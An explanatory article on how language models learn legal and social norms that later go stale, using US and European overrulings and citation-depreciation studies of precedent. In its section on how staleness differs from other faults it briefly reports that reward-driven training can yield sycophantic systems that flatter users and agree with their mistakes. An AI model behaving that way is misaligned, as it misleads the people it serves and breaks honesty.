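# Norms frozen at training time and the law and values that change afterwards

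## How models learn norms and how courts change the law

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks by producing text. It acquires its abilities from a very large body of writing that ends at some date. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up norms, which are legal, moral or social rules or standards about what may, must or must not be done. After that date, courts abandon rules, legislatures amend statutes and public opinion changes, so a model that people consult about a contract or a dismissal may apply a rule that no longer holds. This section explains how developers build and retire models and how courts make and unmake law.

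### From training text to a released model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text collected from the internet, books and other sources. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody enters a list of rules at this stage. The model trains on statutes, judgments, textbooks and forum arguments in the same way, and a rule that thousands of documents state in similar words strongly affects the weights. The weights contain no separate record of when each rule was in force.

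The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. For some models, the developer gives two dates. Anthropic (2026) states in its Transparency Hub that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public internet text up to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training text has little on the last months before the cutoff. This matters especially for law, because the commentary explaining a judgment and the later cases applying it appear over years.

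A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which people or another AI model judge its answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe the main approaches as a combination of human and AI feedback, with the developer's own written specifications as the standard. A specification, which some companies call a constitution, sets out how a developer's model should behave. Anthropic used human and AI feedback on Sonnet 4.5, and it describes the post-training of its late-2026 models as aiming at the values in Claude's constitution. For two models of May 2025, it also drew on principles from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. A finished model can therefore contain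 norms of quite different dates, which come from the pretraining text, the people who judged its answers, and the version of the specification its developer used.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes its specification as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. The hard rules require models, among other things, to avoid behaviour that could violate laws, but they do not state what the law is. For that, the model depends on what it learned in training, unless someone supplies newer information. Much the same is true of the guidance on following social norms that OpenAI added in October 2026, which Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*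 (2026).

Specifications also change while models are in use. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind an update. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. Mismatches also arise because no training process covers every situation, and a model that produced the right outputs in training may behave differently in circumstances unlike those in training.

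### What can still reach a model after release

After a developer releases a model, the weights of that version normally stay fixed, and improvements go into a new version with its own name or date. People can still change the text that the model receives along with a question.

Part of that text is instructions. Some come from the user, and the business that runs the service often adds others in a system prompt, which applies to every conversation. These instructions can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics, where each pair asked for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. With no added instructions, the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt tells the model to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints, the rate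 was 60.2%.

A model can also get current law from documents, such as a statute that a user pastes in or text that the surrounding software retrieves from a database. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, which a system could query while preparing an answer. Many models can also search the web, although an administrator can disable that tool, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Neither instructions nor documents change the model's weights, so unless someone supplies them again in the next conversation, the model relies on what it learned in training. Developers can also retrain a model or edit it directly, though both have drawbacks.

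How long a version stays in use therefore matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has recently gone through every stage. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported its launch on 29 September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company deprecated it a year and a day later, meaning the model still worked but Anthropic no longer recommended it. Anthropic retired the model two months after that, and requests to it began to fail.

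| Date | Stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Months since the end of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of its most reliable knowledge | 0 |
| July 2025 | End of its public internet text | 6 |
| 29 September 2025 | Release | 8 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deprecation | 20 |
| 30 November 2026 | Retirement | 22 |

On the model's last day of service, its newest public internet text was sixteen months old. Claude Opus 3 had training data up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and developers could use it through Anthropic's own interface until 5 January 2026, more than 28 months later. The wait between cutoff and release has become shorter, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. But Anthropic may retire that model no earlier than 22 September 2027, when the cutoff will be almost fifteen months old.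 These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own schedules, so a version can remain in use elsewhere after its developer has withdrawn it.

### How a court decision becomes law for later cases

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case and so needs further rulings to settle the hard ones. Courts have made such rulings for centuries and have developed fairly definite practices for deciding when an old ruling still applies.

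In a common-law system, such as that of England or the United States, courts usually give reasons for their decisions, and those reasons can govern later disputes between other people. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or treat as a reason to decide alike. Lawyers call the practice of following precedent *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". The Congressional Research Service traced the American version in a 2018 report to eighteenth-century England, where the jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that judges should follow precedents unless the precedents were "flatly absurd or unjust". Defenders of the practice argue that it makes the law predictable and saves people from arguing settled questions again, while critics answer that it can also preserve mistakes.

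How strongly a precedent binds depends on the rank of the court that made it. In the US federal system, district courts hold trials, courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court stands above both. A lower court must follow the decisions of the higher courts in its own jurisdiction, even if its judges disagree with them. A district court in Texas must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for its region, but not the court of appeals that covers California. The law on a question may therefore differ between the two states for a time. Courts are less strictly bound by their own earlier decisions. The Supreme Court treats following its own precedents as a matter of policy, which it weighs against the merits of the old decision.

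A court that dislikes a precedent, or doubts that it fits, can distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts or the law that makes the old rule inapplicable to the new dispute. Suppose a court has held a shop liable to a customer who slipped on a spill that the staff knew about. A later court may distinguish that decision if the spill happened seconds before the fall and no employee could have seen it. The first decision remains good law, but its scope is now clearer, and narrower than some readers had assumed. If courts keep drawing such distinctions, a precedent may eventually apply to very few cases even though no court has rejected it.

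To overrule a precedent is to declare that courts should no longer follow it. A court can do this to its own decisions and to those of the courts below it, never to those of a court above. For the Supreme Court, disagreement with the old reasoning is not enough. It has said that it needs a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", and the Congressional Research Service identified several considerations that it weighs when the precedent concerns the Constitution:

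- how well the earlier judges reasoned;
- whether lower courts can apply the rule in practice;
- whether the decision still fits with related ones;
- whether judges and society now understand the underlying facts differently, as happened with the stigma that racial segregation placed on schoolchildren;
- how far people, companies and public bodies have relied on the rule.

The Court has never given a complete list of these factors or explained how it ranks them, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that overrulings are hard to predict. The Court overruled four longstanding precedents in its 2017–2018 term alone, including a 1977 decision on the fees that public employees paid to unions.

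When a court overrules an earlier decision, the old opinion stays in the law reports, and the later judgments and textbooks that relied on it remain available too. A developer who gathers legal text will probably collect a lot of this older material along with the decision that overruled it.

Judges developed much of the common law on contracts and accidental injury, but a legislature can generally replace their rules by passing a statute. It can also amend a statute if it disagrees with how courts have read it. Decisions about the meaning of the US Constitution are harder to change, because Congress cannot reverse them by ordinary legislation. Up to 2018, constitutional amendments had overturned only five Supreme Court precedents. The Court gives this difficulty as its reason for holding less firmly to constitutional precedents than to its readings of statutes, where Congress can correct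 an error.

Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, start from codes enacted by the legislature. A judgment formally decides only the case before the court, with some exceptions for constitutional courts. Lower courts still usually follow a settled line of decisions from the highest courts. Much of the change in the law therefore comes through amendments to the codes, but a high court can also depart from its own earlier decisions.

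### A question asked after an overruling

The US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on 29 June 2026 (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). That 1935 decision had let Congress protect the members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at the president's will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). Claude Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, before the ruling, and Anthropic lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest date for the model's retirement.

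Suppose that in early June 2027, almost a year after the ruling, a law student asks Fable 5 whether the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over a disagreement about policy. The student's university has disabled web search. Ninety years of judgments and textbooks in the training text support the answer "no, only for cause, such as neglect of duty". The training text cannot include the ruling, but it may include reports that the Court had agreed to reconsider the question, in which case the model might add that the rule was under challenge. The student has no particular reason to doubt the answer and copies it into an essay.

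## What makes a learned norm out of date

The answer that the law student received from Fable 5 would have been correct before the Supreme Court's ruling. It rests on a stale norm, which is a norm that a model still applies although the law or social standard from which the model learned it has since changed. Three conditions have to hold:

- the norm was once in force in some place or community, and the model learned it from text about that period;
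- a court, a legislature or the community itself has since changed it;
- the model applies the old version to a situation that the new version governs.

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main road from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour on 1 March. A model that advises a driver in April to stay below 50 is applying an out-of-date norm. But if the driver asks about a fine for a trip in February, 50 is the correct limit to use, because it was in force then.

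A learned norm can be out of date even if the change came before the training cutoff. If a limit had been 50 for thirty years and changed about two months before the cutoff, the training data would contain thirty years of documents with the old number and only two months of documents with the new one. The model might still answer 50.

Laws usually change on a specific date, while social norms change gradually as people stop following or defending them. A model's version of a social norm can therefore be out of date for some of its users and current for others.

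### How staleness differs from other faults

A model might say that the town's limit is 60 because someone on a forum got it wrong, although the limit was never 60. More accurate text from the same year would fix that mistake but not staleness, since the documents from before 1 March correctly give the limit as 50. A tester can usually tell the two faults apart by checking the model's answers against the law on the date of its training cutoff and against the law today. An answer that was right at the cutoff but is wrong today is stale. If the law changed before the cutoff, the tester has to use the law from before the change for the first check.

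A model's values can also shift during training. Developers often reward answers that people rate as helpful, and Kolt and colleagues note that such stand-ins for good behaviour sometimes produce sycophantic systems, which flatter users and agree with their mistakes. In that case, training has moved the model away from people's standard of honesty, which has not changed.

Lock-in occurs when widespread use of models with older norms slows change in society's norms. In 2021, researchers worried that a model trained on one period's language would keep producing that period's categories, for instance by defining a family as a married man and woman with children. People who read such text might adopt its wording, and developers would then train the next models on what those people wrote. English speakers were already moving away from calling every unknown doctor "he", and Merriam-Webster had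 made the singular "they" its word of the year for 2019. A model that kept using "he" might make this change harder. The researchers wanted developers to keep updating models with newer and broader text. Some evidence suggested this would help, because models did worse on text from outside their training period, and newer data improved their results but increasing model size alone did not.

Staleness is a gap between a model's norms and those of the society around it, and lock-in narrows that gap by slowing change in society's norms. If AI use stopped a society's norms from changing at all, none of its models would become stale. A low rate of stale answers on social questions may therefore be a result of lock-in.

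### Knowledge, behaviour and method

A model can describe the current law correctly and still follow the old law when it carries out a task. For example, older Supreme Court decisions prevented American states from making a retailer collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state. The Court overturned those decisions in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, as the Congressional Research Service reported in 2018. A model with outdated knowledge would tell a shop owner that the old rule still holds. Another model might explain *Wayfair* correctly when the owner asks about it, but when the owner has it build an online shop, it might follow older tutorials and set the tax to zero for every state where the owner has no premises.

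Testers can easily miss an outdated disposition. According to Kolt and colleagues, current evaluations mainly measure how well models carry out legal tasks, and few measure whether an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) complies with the law while doing other work.

Methods of interpretation go out of date too. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, federal courts that found a statute unclear accepted the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to decide for themselves what the statute means. A model trained on forty years of judgments that applied *Chevron* may be able to report the 2024 decision but still analyse such disputes the old way. If a user asks about an unclear safety statute, the model might accept the agency's interpretation as reasonable without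 working out what the statute means.

An outdated legal method probably does more damage than a single outdated rule, because it can lead a model to wrong conclusions about unamended statutes and questions no court has answered. Kolt and colleagues also propose that AI systems use legal methods to interpret vague wording in their own instructions, such as "respect privacy". If developers adopted this proposal, an outdated method could affect how a model handles all kinds of requests, not only legal ones.

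### Fixed norms and referring norms

"Drive at no more than 50 on the main road" is a fixed norm, because the model has learned the limit itself. "Obey the posted limit" is a referring norm, because it refers to whatever limit is in force. When the town posts a new limit, the fixed norm goes out of date and the referring norm remains correct, though a driver who follows it still has to look at the sign.

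In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue for building AI agents on a referring norm. Earlier legal scholars had mostly imagined that programmers would translate a small number of laws into code before a system went into use. O'Keefe and colleagues reject this approach, even with occasional updates to the code, and want developers to design agents that follow the law in general. They point out that models can already interpret statutes in ordinary language and use search tools to consult current statutes and cases. They expect future agents to find the applicable laws, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. OpenAI's hard rule that its models avoid behaviour that could violate laws is also a referring norm.

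Referring norms can also go out of date, though probably less often. A model that had learned to treat the House of Lords as the final authority on English law would have been out of date from October 2009, when the UK Supreme Court took over that role. Referring norms also work better for law than for manners, because legislatures publish their statutes and there is no official text of what people now consider polite. A model that has learned to "follow current social norms" has to infer them from whatever people happen to have written.

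### The claim that the target updates "automatically"

Kolt and colleagues count the law's capacity to change among the reasons for legal alignment, their name for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The target of legal alignment, they write, is updated "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws and as courts interpret them. Their argument has roughly this form:

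1. Legal alignment aims an AI system at the law in force, whatever that is at the time.
2. Legislatures and courts keep changing the law in force through their ordinary work.
3. The target therefore changes without any action by the developer.

This is mostly sound, but Kolt and colleagues note that developers would have to choose which jurisdictions and areas of law a system should comply with. A statute in an area the developers had left out would not become part of the target until somebody added it.

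A model stays current only if its behaviour changes whenever the target does. As the law student's question shows, this doesn't happen when the model's weights are fixed. A search tool can supply the current law or values, but it helps only if it is switched on and finds the right document, and if the model then follows that text over what it learned in training. Designing an agent around a referring norm gives it a reason to look up the law, but the search can still fail.

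Kolt and colleagues do not assert the further premise. A few lines after the claim, they acknowledge the technical challenge of making AI systems incorporate frequent and potentially substantial changes in the law. They add that developers and researchers will need to keep updating both the legal materials used to improve systems and the tests used to check them. An old test can hide the problem, since a 2025 answer key would mark the law student's answer as correct.

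The automatic update to the standard is still useful. When a company writes the rules itself, an outdated rule remains the official standard until the company revises it. Under legal alignment, the standard changes on the day of the ruling, so users and auditors can cite a public source to show that the model is wrong.

### How norms change and what record each change leaves

A model's chance of learning about a change depends partly on what people write about it. Courts leave the clearest record when they openly overrule a decision. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It upheld the core of *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). According to the Congressional Research Service, several justices in the *Casey* majority had significant doubts about *Roe*'s reasoning. They gave weight to people's reliance on the right,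 the Court's legitimacy and precedent. On 24 June 2022, the Court overruled both decisions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and returned the question to elected legislatures.

The *Dobbs* opinion explicitly overrules *Roe* and *Casey*, and journalists, lawyers and state officials wrote about it at length. A model whose training data runs well past the decision was almost certainly trained on this information. But the older text is still in circulation. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report describes *Casey* as a decision to keep a precedent, which was accurate at the time, but nothing in the report shows that *Casey* was overruled four years later. To reconcile such documents with newer ones, a model has to connect each statement with its date.

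The end of the test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971) is much harder to date. The test required courts to consider the purpose and effect of a government action, and whether it entangled the government too much with religion, when deciding if the action breached the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Bradley and Grove's *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* reports that many justices criticised the test over the following decades, and that the Court ignored it in a number of decisions without expressly overruling it. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the majority declared that the Court had "long ago" "abandoned" the test, but did not explain exactly when or how. The dissenting justices regarded *Kennedy* itself as the first official overruling. Whether a model with a 2021 training cutoff learned a norm that was already out of date therefore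 depends on which side was right.

*Lemon* is an example of a disfavoured precedent, a decision that the court above has criticised, narrowed or ignored without overruling it. Bradley and Grove identify five signals of disfavour, and a model can learn much more from some of them than from others. The Supreme Court may criticise the precedent in later opinions, or distinguish or narrow it, and both usually produce text that names the precedent. But the Court may also stop citing it, decide related cases in ways that seem inconsistent with it, or adopt a general method of interpretation that undermines its basis. A model learns nothing directly about *Lemon* from an opinion that leaves it out, and would need commentary by somebody who noticed the omission. Silence has also confused some lower courts.

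Courts write a lot about a rule when they narrow it, but that text can mislead a model about how widely the rule still applies. In *Bivens* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed people to claim damages from federal officials who had violated their constitutional rights. The Court has never overruled the decision, but Bradley and Grove report that it has rejected every *Bivens* claim it has considered since 1980 and now calls the remedy "disfavored". A court that rejects such a claim normally explains what *Bivens* allowed before giving reasons why the new case is different. The fixed norm "people can sue federal officials for damages under the Constitution" therefore keeps appearing in recent documents. It remains true for a narrow set of facts, but its scope is out of date. A model has to learn from the outcomes that the exception now covers more cases than the rule.

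The Supreme Court neglected *Chevron* for years before openly overruling it. According to Bradley and Grove, for about a decade the Court often decided cases about agencies' interpretations of statutes without citing *Chevron*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. The training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff would have included thousands of older documents containing the doctrine, but only careful commentary would have indicated that the Court no longer used it. The Court made the change explicit on 28 June 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a case it had taken solely to consider whether to overrule or clarify the doctrine.

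Even with that clear record, a model that had learned only that *Chevron* was overruled might wrongly discard decades of valid rulings. The Court overruled the method, but earlier decisions that particular agency actions were lawful remain precedents, including the ruling on the Clean Air Act in *Chevron* itself. The American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* notes this limit while criticising the decision as broader than necessary.

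*Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision behind the law student's question, combines several of these patterns. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces its decline. The 1935 Court reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission exercised "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power, but no executive power. In 1988 the Court remarked that people would now consider the commission executive, at least to some degree. In cases from 2010 to 2024, it grew more sceptical of limits on the president's power to dismiss officials and came to describe *Humphrey's Executor* as an exception for expert boards without substantial executive power. It said the 1935 view of the commission had "not withstood the test of time", but left the decision formally in place.

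The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* quotes Chief Justice Roberts: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." There were signs of the change well before Fable 5's cutoff. Bradley and Grove, whose article went to press before the ruling, mention both the narrowing of the precedent and the Court's agreement in September 2025 to reconsider it.

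The new norm also has limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". According to the Congressional Research Service, dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now appear legally vulnerable, and the Court did not decide the status of bodies such as the Tax Court. If the student had asked about a Federal Reserve governor, an answer based on the old law would still have been right.

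When a legislature overrides a court decision, there may be no later judgment that rejects it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an employee had complained too late about unequal pay, because the 180 days for filing a complaint ran from the employer's original pay decisions. Congress responded with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, under which each payment affected by a discriminatory decision starts a new filing period. The Act names the case in its opening findings, which helps a model connect the two. Many amendments only replace words in a statute, and the judgment that interpreted the old words stays in the law reports. Someone who searched later opinions for "overruled" could easily miss the change.

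A norm can change even when the words of the law stay the same. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights described the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 as a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life. In *Rees v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Court held that Britain's refusal to change the birth register for a transgender man did not violate Article 8, though it added that the need for legal measures should remain under review. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), it held that Britain had violated Article 8 by failing to give legal recognition to a transgender woman. Critics object that this approach lets judges impose duties that governments never accepted when they signed. A model that had memorized only the Convention would miss the change between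 these rulings, because the text of Article 8 was the same in 1986 and 2002. Only the judgments and the writing about them record the change.

### Whether the old norm was ever right

The definition of a stale norm assumes that the norm was once in force. Under an old theory of judging, called the declaratory theory, an overruled precedent was never in force. Blackstone thought that judges find and declare law rather than make it. When they reject an earlier decision as absurd or unjust, they declare "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was not law". If this theory is correct, a model that learned *Humphrey's Executor* learned a mistake that courts had been making for ninety years, rather than a norm that later expired.

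Modern courts still write this way. In *Slaughter*, according to *A President Unbound*, the majority relied on the original intent of the Constitution and concluded that earlier courts had wrongly decided *Humphrey's Executor* and all the cases that applied it. Courts that use the living-instrument doctrine come closer to admitting that the law itself changes, because they cite present-day conditions as part of the reason for a new interpretation.

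The definition can leave this dispute unsettled by treating a norm as in force when courts and officials would have applied it at the time. In 1990, a lawyer who told a trade commissioner that the president could not dismiss them over a policy disagreement was giving good advice, and a client who relied on it would probably have won in court. The declaratory theory would treat that lawyer like someone who had misread the case. But the two errors differ in practice, because better legal text from 1990 could have corrected the misreading but could not have revealed a ruling from 2026.

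The theory that judges never change the law still affects how courts treat past events. In *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998), a bank had paid money to local councils under financial contracts that lawyers generally believed to be valid. The House of Lords later held that councils had no power to make such contracts, and the bank asked for its money back because it had paid by mistake. The judges ruled by three votes to two that a payment could count as a mistake even if it followed the settled understanding of the law at the time. One of the dissenters, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, called the theory a fairy tale that nobody believed any longer.

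American courts also apply many new rulings to events that took place before the ruling. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply the same rule in every case still open on direct review, regardless of when the events occurred. Statutes more often apply only to later conduct, like the town's speed limit, but a legislature can decide otherwise. Congress made the Ledbetter Act effective as if it had passed the day before the Supreme Court ruling it overrode. A model that always used the law in force on the day of the events would therefore sometimes apply an out-of-date norm.

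The opposite policy, always using the newest law, also leads to errors. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that state juries must be unanimous to convict a person of a serious crime. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, it refused to apply the new rule to prisoners whose ordinary appeals had already ended, including Thedrick Edwards, whom a Louisiana jury had convicted in 2007 without a unanimous vote. A model that had replaced the old jury rule with the new one would wrongly treat the conviction of a prisoner in his position as invalid.

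## How fast citations to a precedent decline

Legal scholars have tried to measure how quickly courts in general move on from their older decisions by counting how often later judges cite a precedent as it ages. For US Supreme Court decisions, their figures imply that citations fall by an average of 3% to 10% a year, depending on the method and the ages compared. These figures measure how much judges use a precedent, and judges can stop using one that is still good law.

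### Precedents as a stock of capital

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, took their model from the economics of investment. A factory's machines lose value as they get older, and the owner buys new ones to replace them. Landes, an economist, and Posner, a law professor, treated precedents in the same way, as a stock of capital that gives people information about which conduct is unlawful and what the penalty may be. Courts add to the stock by publishing decisions on legal questions. If d is the depreciation rate, the stock changes from one year to the next as follows:

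stock next year = new precedents + (1 − d) × stock this year

With a stock of 1,000, a depreciation rate of 4.2% and 100 new precedents, next year's stock is 100 + 958 = 1,058.

A precedent becomes less useful as circumstances change. A decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons loses some of its value when people switch to cars, and a new statute can make a whole line of decisions irrelevant. Landes and Posner measure this decline as the average loss of value across precedents, because the average covers precedents that disappear as well as those that only weaken. A rate of 10% therefore means that the average precedent loses a tenth of its value each year, not that courts reject one precedent in ten.

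In the model, the stock also recovers. As precedents lose value, court decisions become harder to predict, so people settle fewer disputes and take more to trial and appeal. The resulting judgments become new precedents. Landes and Posner found some support for this in a comparison of fields of law. Where the depreciation rate was 10% higher, courts produced new precedents about 7% faster relative to the existing stock.

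### From citation counts to a yearly rate

The largest of the three samples consisted of 658 decisions by federal courts of appeals from January 1974 to the summer of 1975, about one in ten of their decisions in that period. The other two were 223 appeals decisions from 1960 and the 156 decisions of the Supreme Court's 1974 term. Research assistants recorded the age of every case that the majority opinions cited. They skipped citations that rejected the earlier case, references to lower-court rulings in the same dispute, and repeated citations on the same point.

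In the 1974–75 appeals sample, the median age of cited Supreme Court decisions was 9.8 years, and the median age of cited decisions from other courts was 4.3 years. The mean ages were about twice as high, at 19.1 and 9.9 years, because a few very old cases raised them. The Supreme Court cited somewhat older cases, with medians of 13 years for its own decisions and 5.4 years for those of other courts.

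These ages do not yet show how fast precedents depreciate. The courts of appeals had been writing more opinions each year, so a judge who chose their precedents at random would still have cited mostly recent ones. Landes and Posner therefore compared the citations to each year's decisions with the number of opinions that courts wrote in that year. Their equation follows from three assumptions about opinions that are t years old:

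1. The number of surviving precedents is proportional to the number of citations, so surviving precedents = k × citations.
2. The number of precedents that courts originally created is proportional to the number of opinions they wrote, so new precedents = m × opinions.
3. Precedents lose value at a constant rate d, so surviving precedents = new precedents × e^(−d·t), where e is about 2.718.

Putting the first two assumptions into the third gives k × citations = m × opinions × e^(−d·t). Dividing both sides by k × opinions and taking natural logarithms then gives the equation they estimated:

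ln(citations/opinions) = a − d·t

The left side is the logarithm of the number of citations per opinion written. On the right, t is the age of the opinions in years and d is the depreciation rate. The constant a equals ln(m/k) and has no legal meaning, because k depends on how many cases the researchers sampled. The full version adds an error term for random differences between years. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line, so the slope of the best-fitting line is an estimate of d.

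Suppose judges cite this year's opinions 50 times per 1,000 opinions, and those from ten years earlier 33 times per 1,000. The natural logarithms of these two rates differ by 0.416, so the annual rate of decline, d, is about 0.042, or 4.2% a year. The half-life, the time the citation rate takes to fall by half, is 0.693 divided by 0.042, or 16.5 years.

Landes and Posner call the first assumption the key one because it lets them use the number of citations to measure the number of surviving precedents. If judges cite ten-year-old decisions twice as often as twenty-year-old ones, the equation implies that twice as many precedents have survived from the more recent year. It also gives popular decisions more weight, since one case cited twice counts as much as two cases cited once each. The assumption holds only if k is the same for precedents of every age. If judges simply prefer a recent case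 to an old one that states the same rule, the equation counts that preference as depreciation.

The table shows the rates at which the 1974–75 appeals sample cited courts other than the Supreme Court, mostly federal courts of appeals. The overall figure covers 629 of the 658 decisions, because the rest cited no such court.

| Field | Decisions in the sample | Depreciation rate per year | Half-life in years |
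|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 629 | 4.2% | 16.5 |
| Common law (contracts, accidents, shipping) | 114 | 4.2% | 16.5 |
| Criminal law | 227 | 4.3% | 16.1 |
| Tax | 33 | 5.2% | 13.3 |
| Labour | 52 | 11.8% | 5.9 |
| Antitrust (competition law) | 12 | 14.2% | 4.9 |
| Civil rights | 43 | 33.1% | 2.1 |

The equation uses a continuous rate, which differs noticeably from the yearly decline only when the rate is high. A continuous rate of 33.1% reduces citations by about 28% over a year.

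The antitrust and civil rights figures are much less reliable than the overall one. Landes and Posner warn that they had only twelve antitrust decisions, and for civil rights they had no count of opinions before 1952. For some years, the sample contained no citations to the opinions courts had written. Zero has no logarithm, so they entered 0.01 citations for those years. In a small field with few citations to older cases, this could make the fitted line much steeper.

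Landes and Posner describe another method that suggests a lower depreciation rate for civil rights precedents. If the number of opinions grows at a constant rate and precedents depreciate at a constant rate, the mean age of the cited cases is 1/(d + g − d·g), where d is the depreciation rate and g is the growth rate divided by one plus the growth rate. The mean age of the cited civil rights cases was 4.0 years, and the number of civil rights opinions had grown by 15.6% a year since 1953, which gives a depreciation rate of about 13%. They doubted that growth had always been so fast, but even growth of 5% a year, roughly the average for all fields, would give a depreciation rate of only about 21%. Civil rights precedents clearly aged quickly in the early 1970s, but the estimate of 33.1% is probably too high.

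The appeals courts' citations to Supreme Court decisions declined somewhat more slowly, by 3.8% a year overall (a half-life of about 18 years) and by less than 4% a year in civil rights cases. Landes and Posner had expected such a difference because the Supreme Court selects cases that raise broad questions. For example, a general principle about liability for accidents can survive changes that would make a rule about railroad flagmen useless.

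They had also expected precedents to depreciate faster where legislatures were busy, but the evidence was mixed. Antitrust precedents depreciated much faster than tax precedents, even though antitrust had seen little new legislation and tax had seen a lot. They used the 1960 sample to test whether the Supreme Court of the 1960s, which had a reputation for discarding older doctrine, had sped up depreciation. The Court's precedents depreciated slightly faster in the 1974–75 sample than in the 1960 sample, but the difference was not statistically significant.

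### Why a constant rate fits the Supreme Court badly

*The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs 2013) followed Supreme Court decisions forward in time, whereas Landes and Posner started from a set of opinions and looked back at the cases cited in them. The study used all 6,299 decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms, according to Lee Epstein's 2014 review in the online law journal Jotwell. Between a decision's first and twentieth year, citations to it fell by about 81% at the Supreme Court and 85% in the courts of appeals.

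An 81% fall over 19 years leaves 19% of the citations. The natural logarithm of 0.19 is −1.66, and dividing that by 19 years gives an average decline of 8.7% a year and a half-life of about eight years. The same calculation for the courts of appeals gives 10.0% a year. The matching rates from the 1970s, for citations to Supreme Court decisions, were much lower, at 3.0% for the Supreme Court and 3.8% for the courts of appeals.

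Most of this gap probably comes from the ages that the researchers compared. Black and Spriggs also report how much citations fall over other periods, and the yearly rates implied by their figures drop sharply as a precedent gets older:

| Age of the precedent | Fall at the Supreme Court | Average rate per year | Fall in the courts of appeals | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to 10 years | 65% | 10.5% | 72% | 12.7% |
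| 1 to 20 years | 81% | 8.7% | 85% | 10.0% |
| 40 to 50 years | 11% | 1.2% | 30% | 3.6% |

Citations to a precedent fall by 11% between the ages of 40 and 50. They would fall by 58% if the Supreme Court's average decline of 8.7% a year applied throughout a precedent's life. Landes and Posner fitted a straight line to decisions up to a century old, so their estimate averages a steep early fall with a long, nearly flat period, and is too low for young precedents and too high for old ones. At 3.0% a year, a precedent would lose only 43% of its citations in 19 years, about half the loss in the later data. The two studies also cover different decades and use different statistical methods, which may explain some of the gap.

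The overall rate of depreciation can slow even if each precedent depreciates at a constant rate. Suppose a year's new decisions attract 100 citations. Eighty go to decisions on narrow points, which depreciate at 20% a year, and twenty go to decisions on lasting principles, which depreciate at 1% a year. After twenty years, the total has fallen by 82%, and nearly all the remaining citations go to the decisions on lasting principles. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the total falls by only about 10%. These invented numbers come close to the real ones for the Supreme Court.

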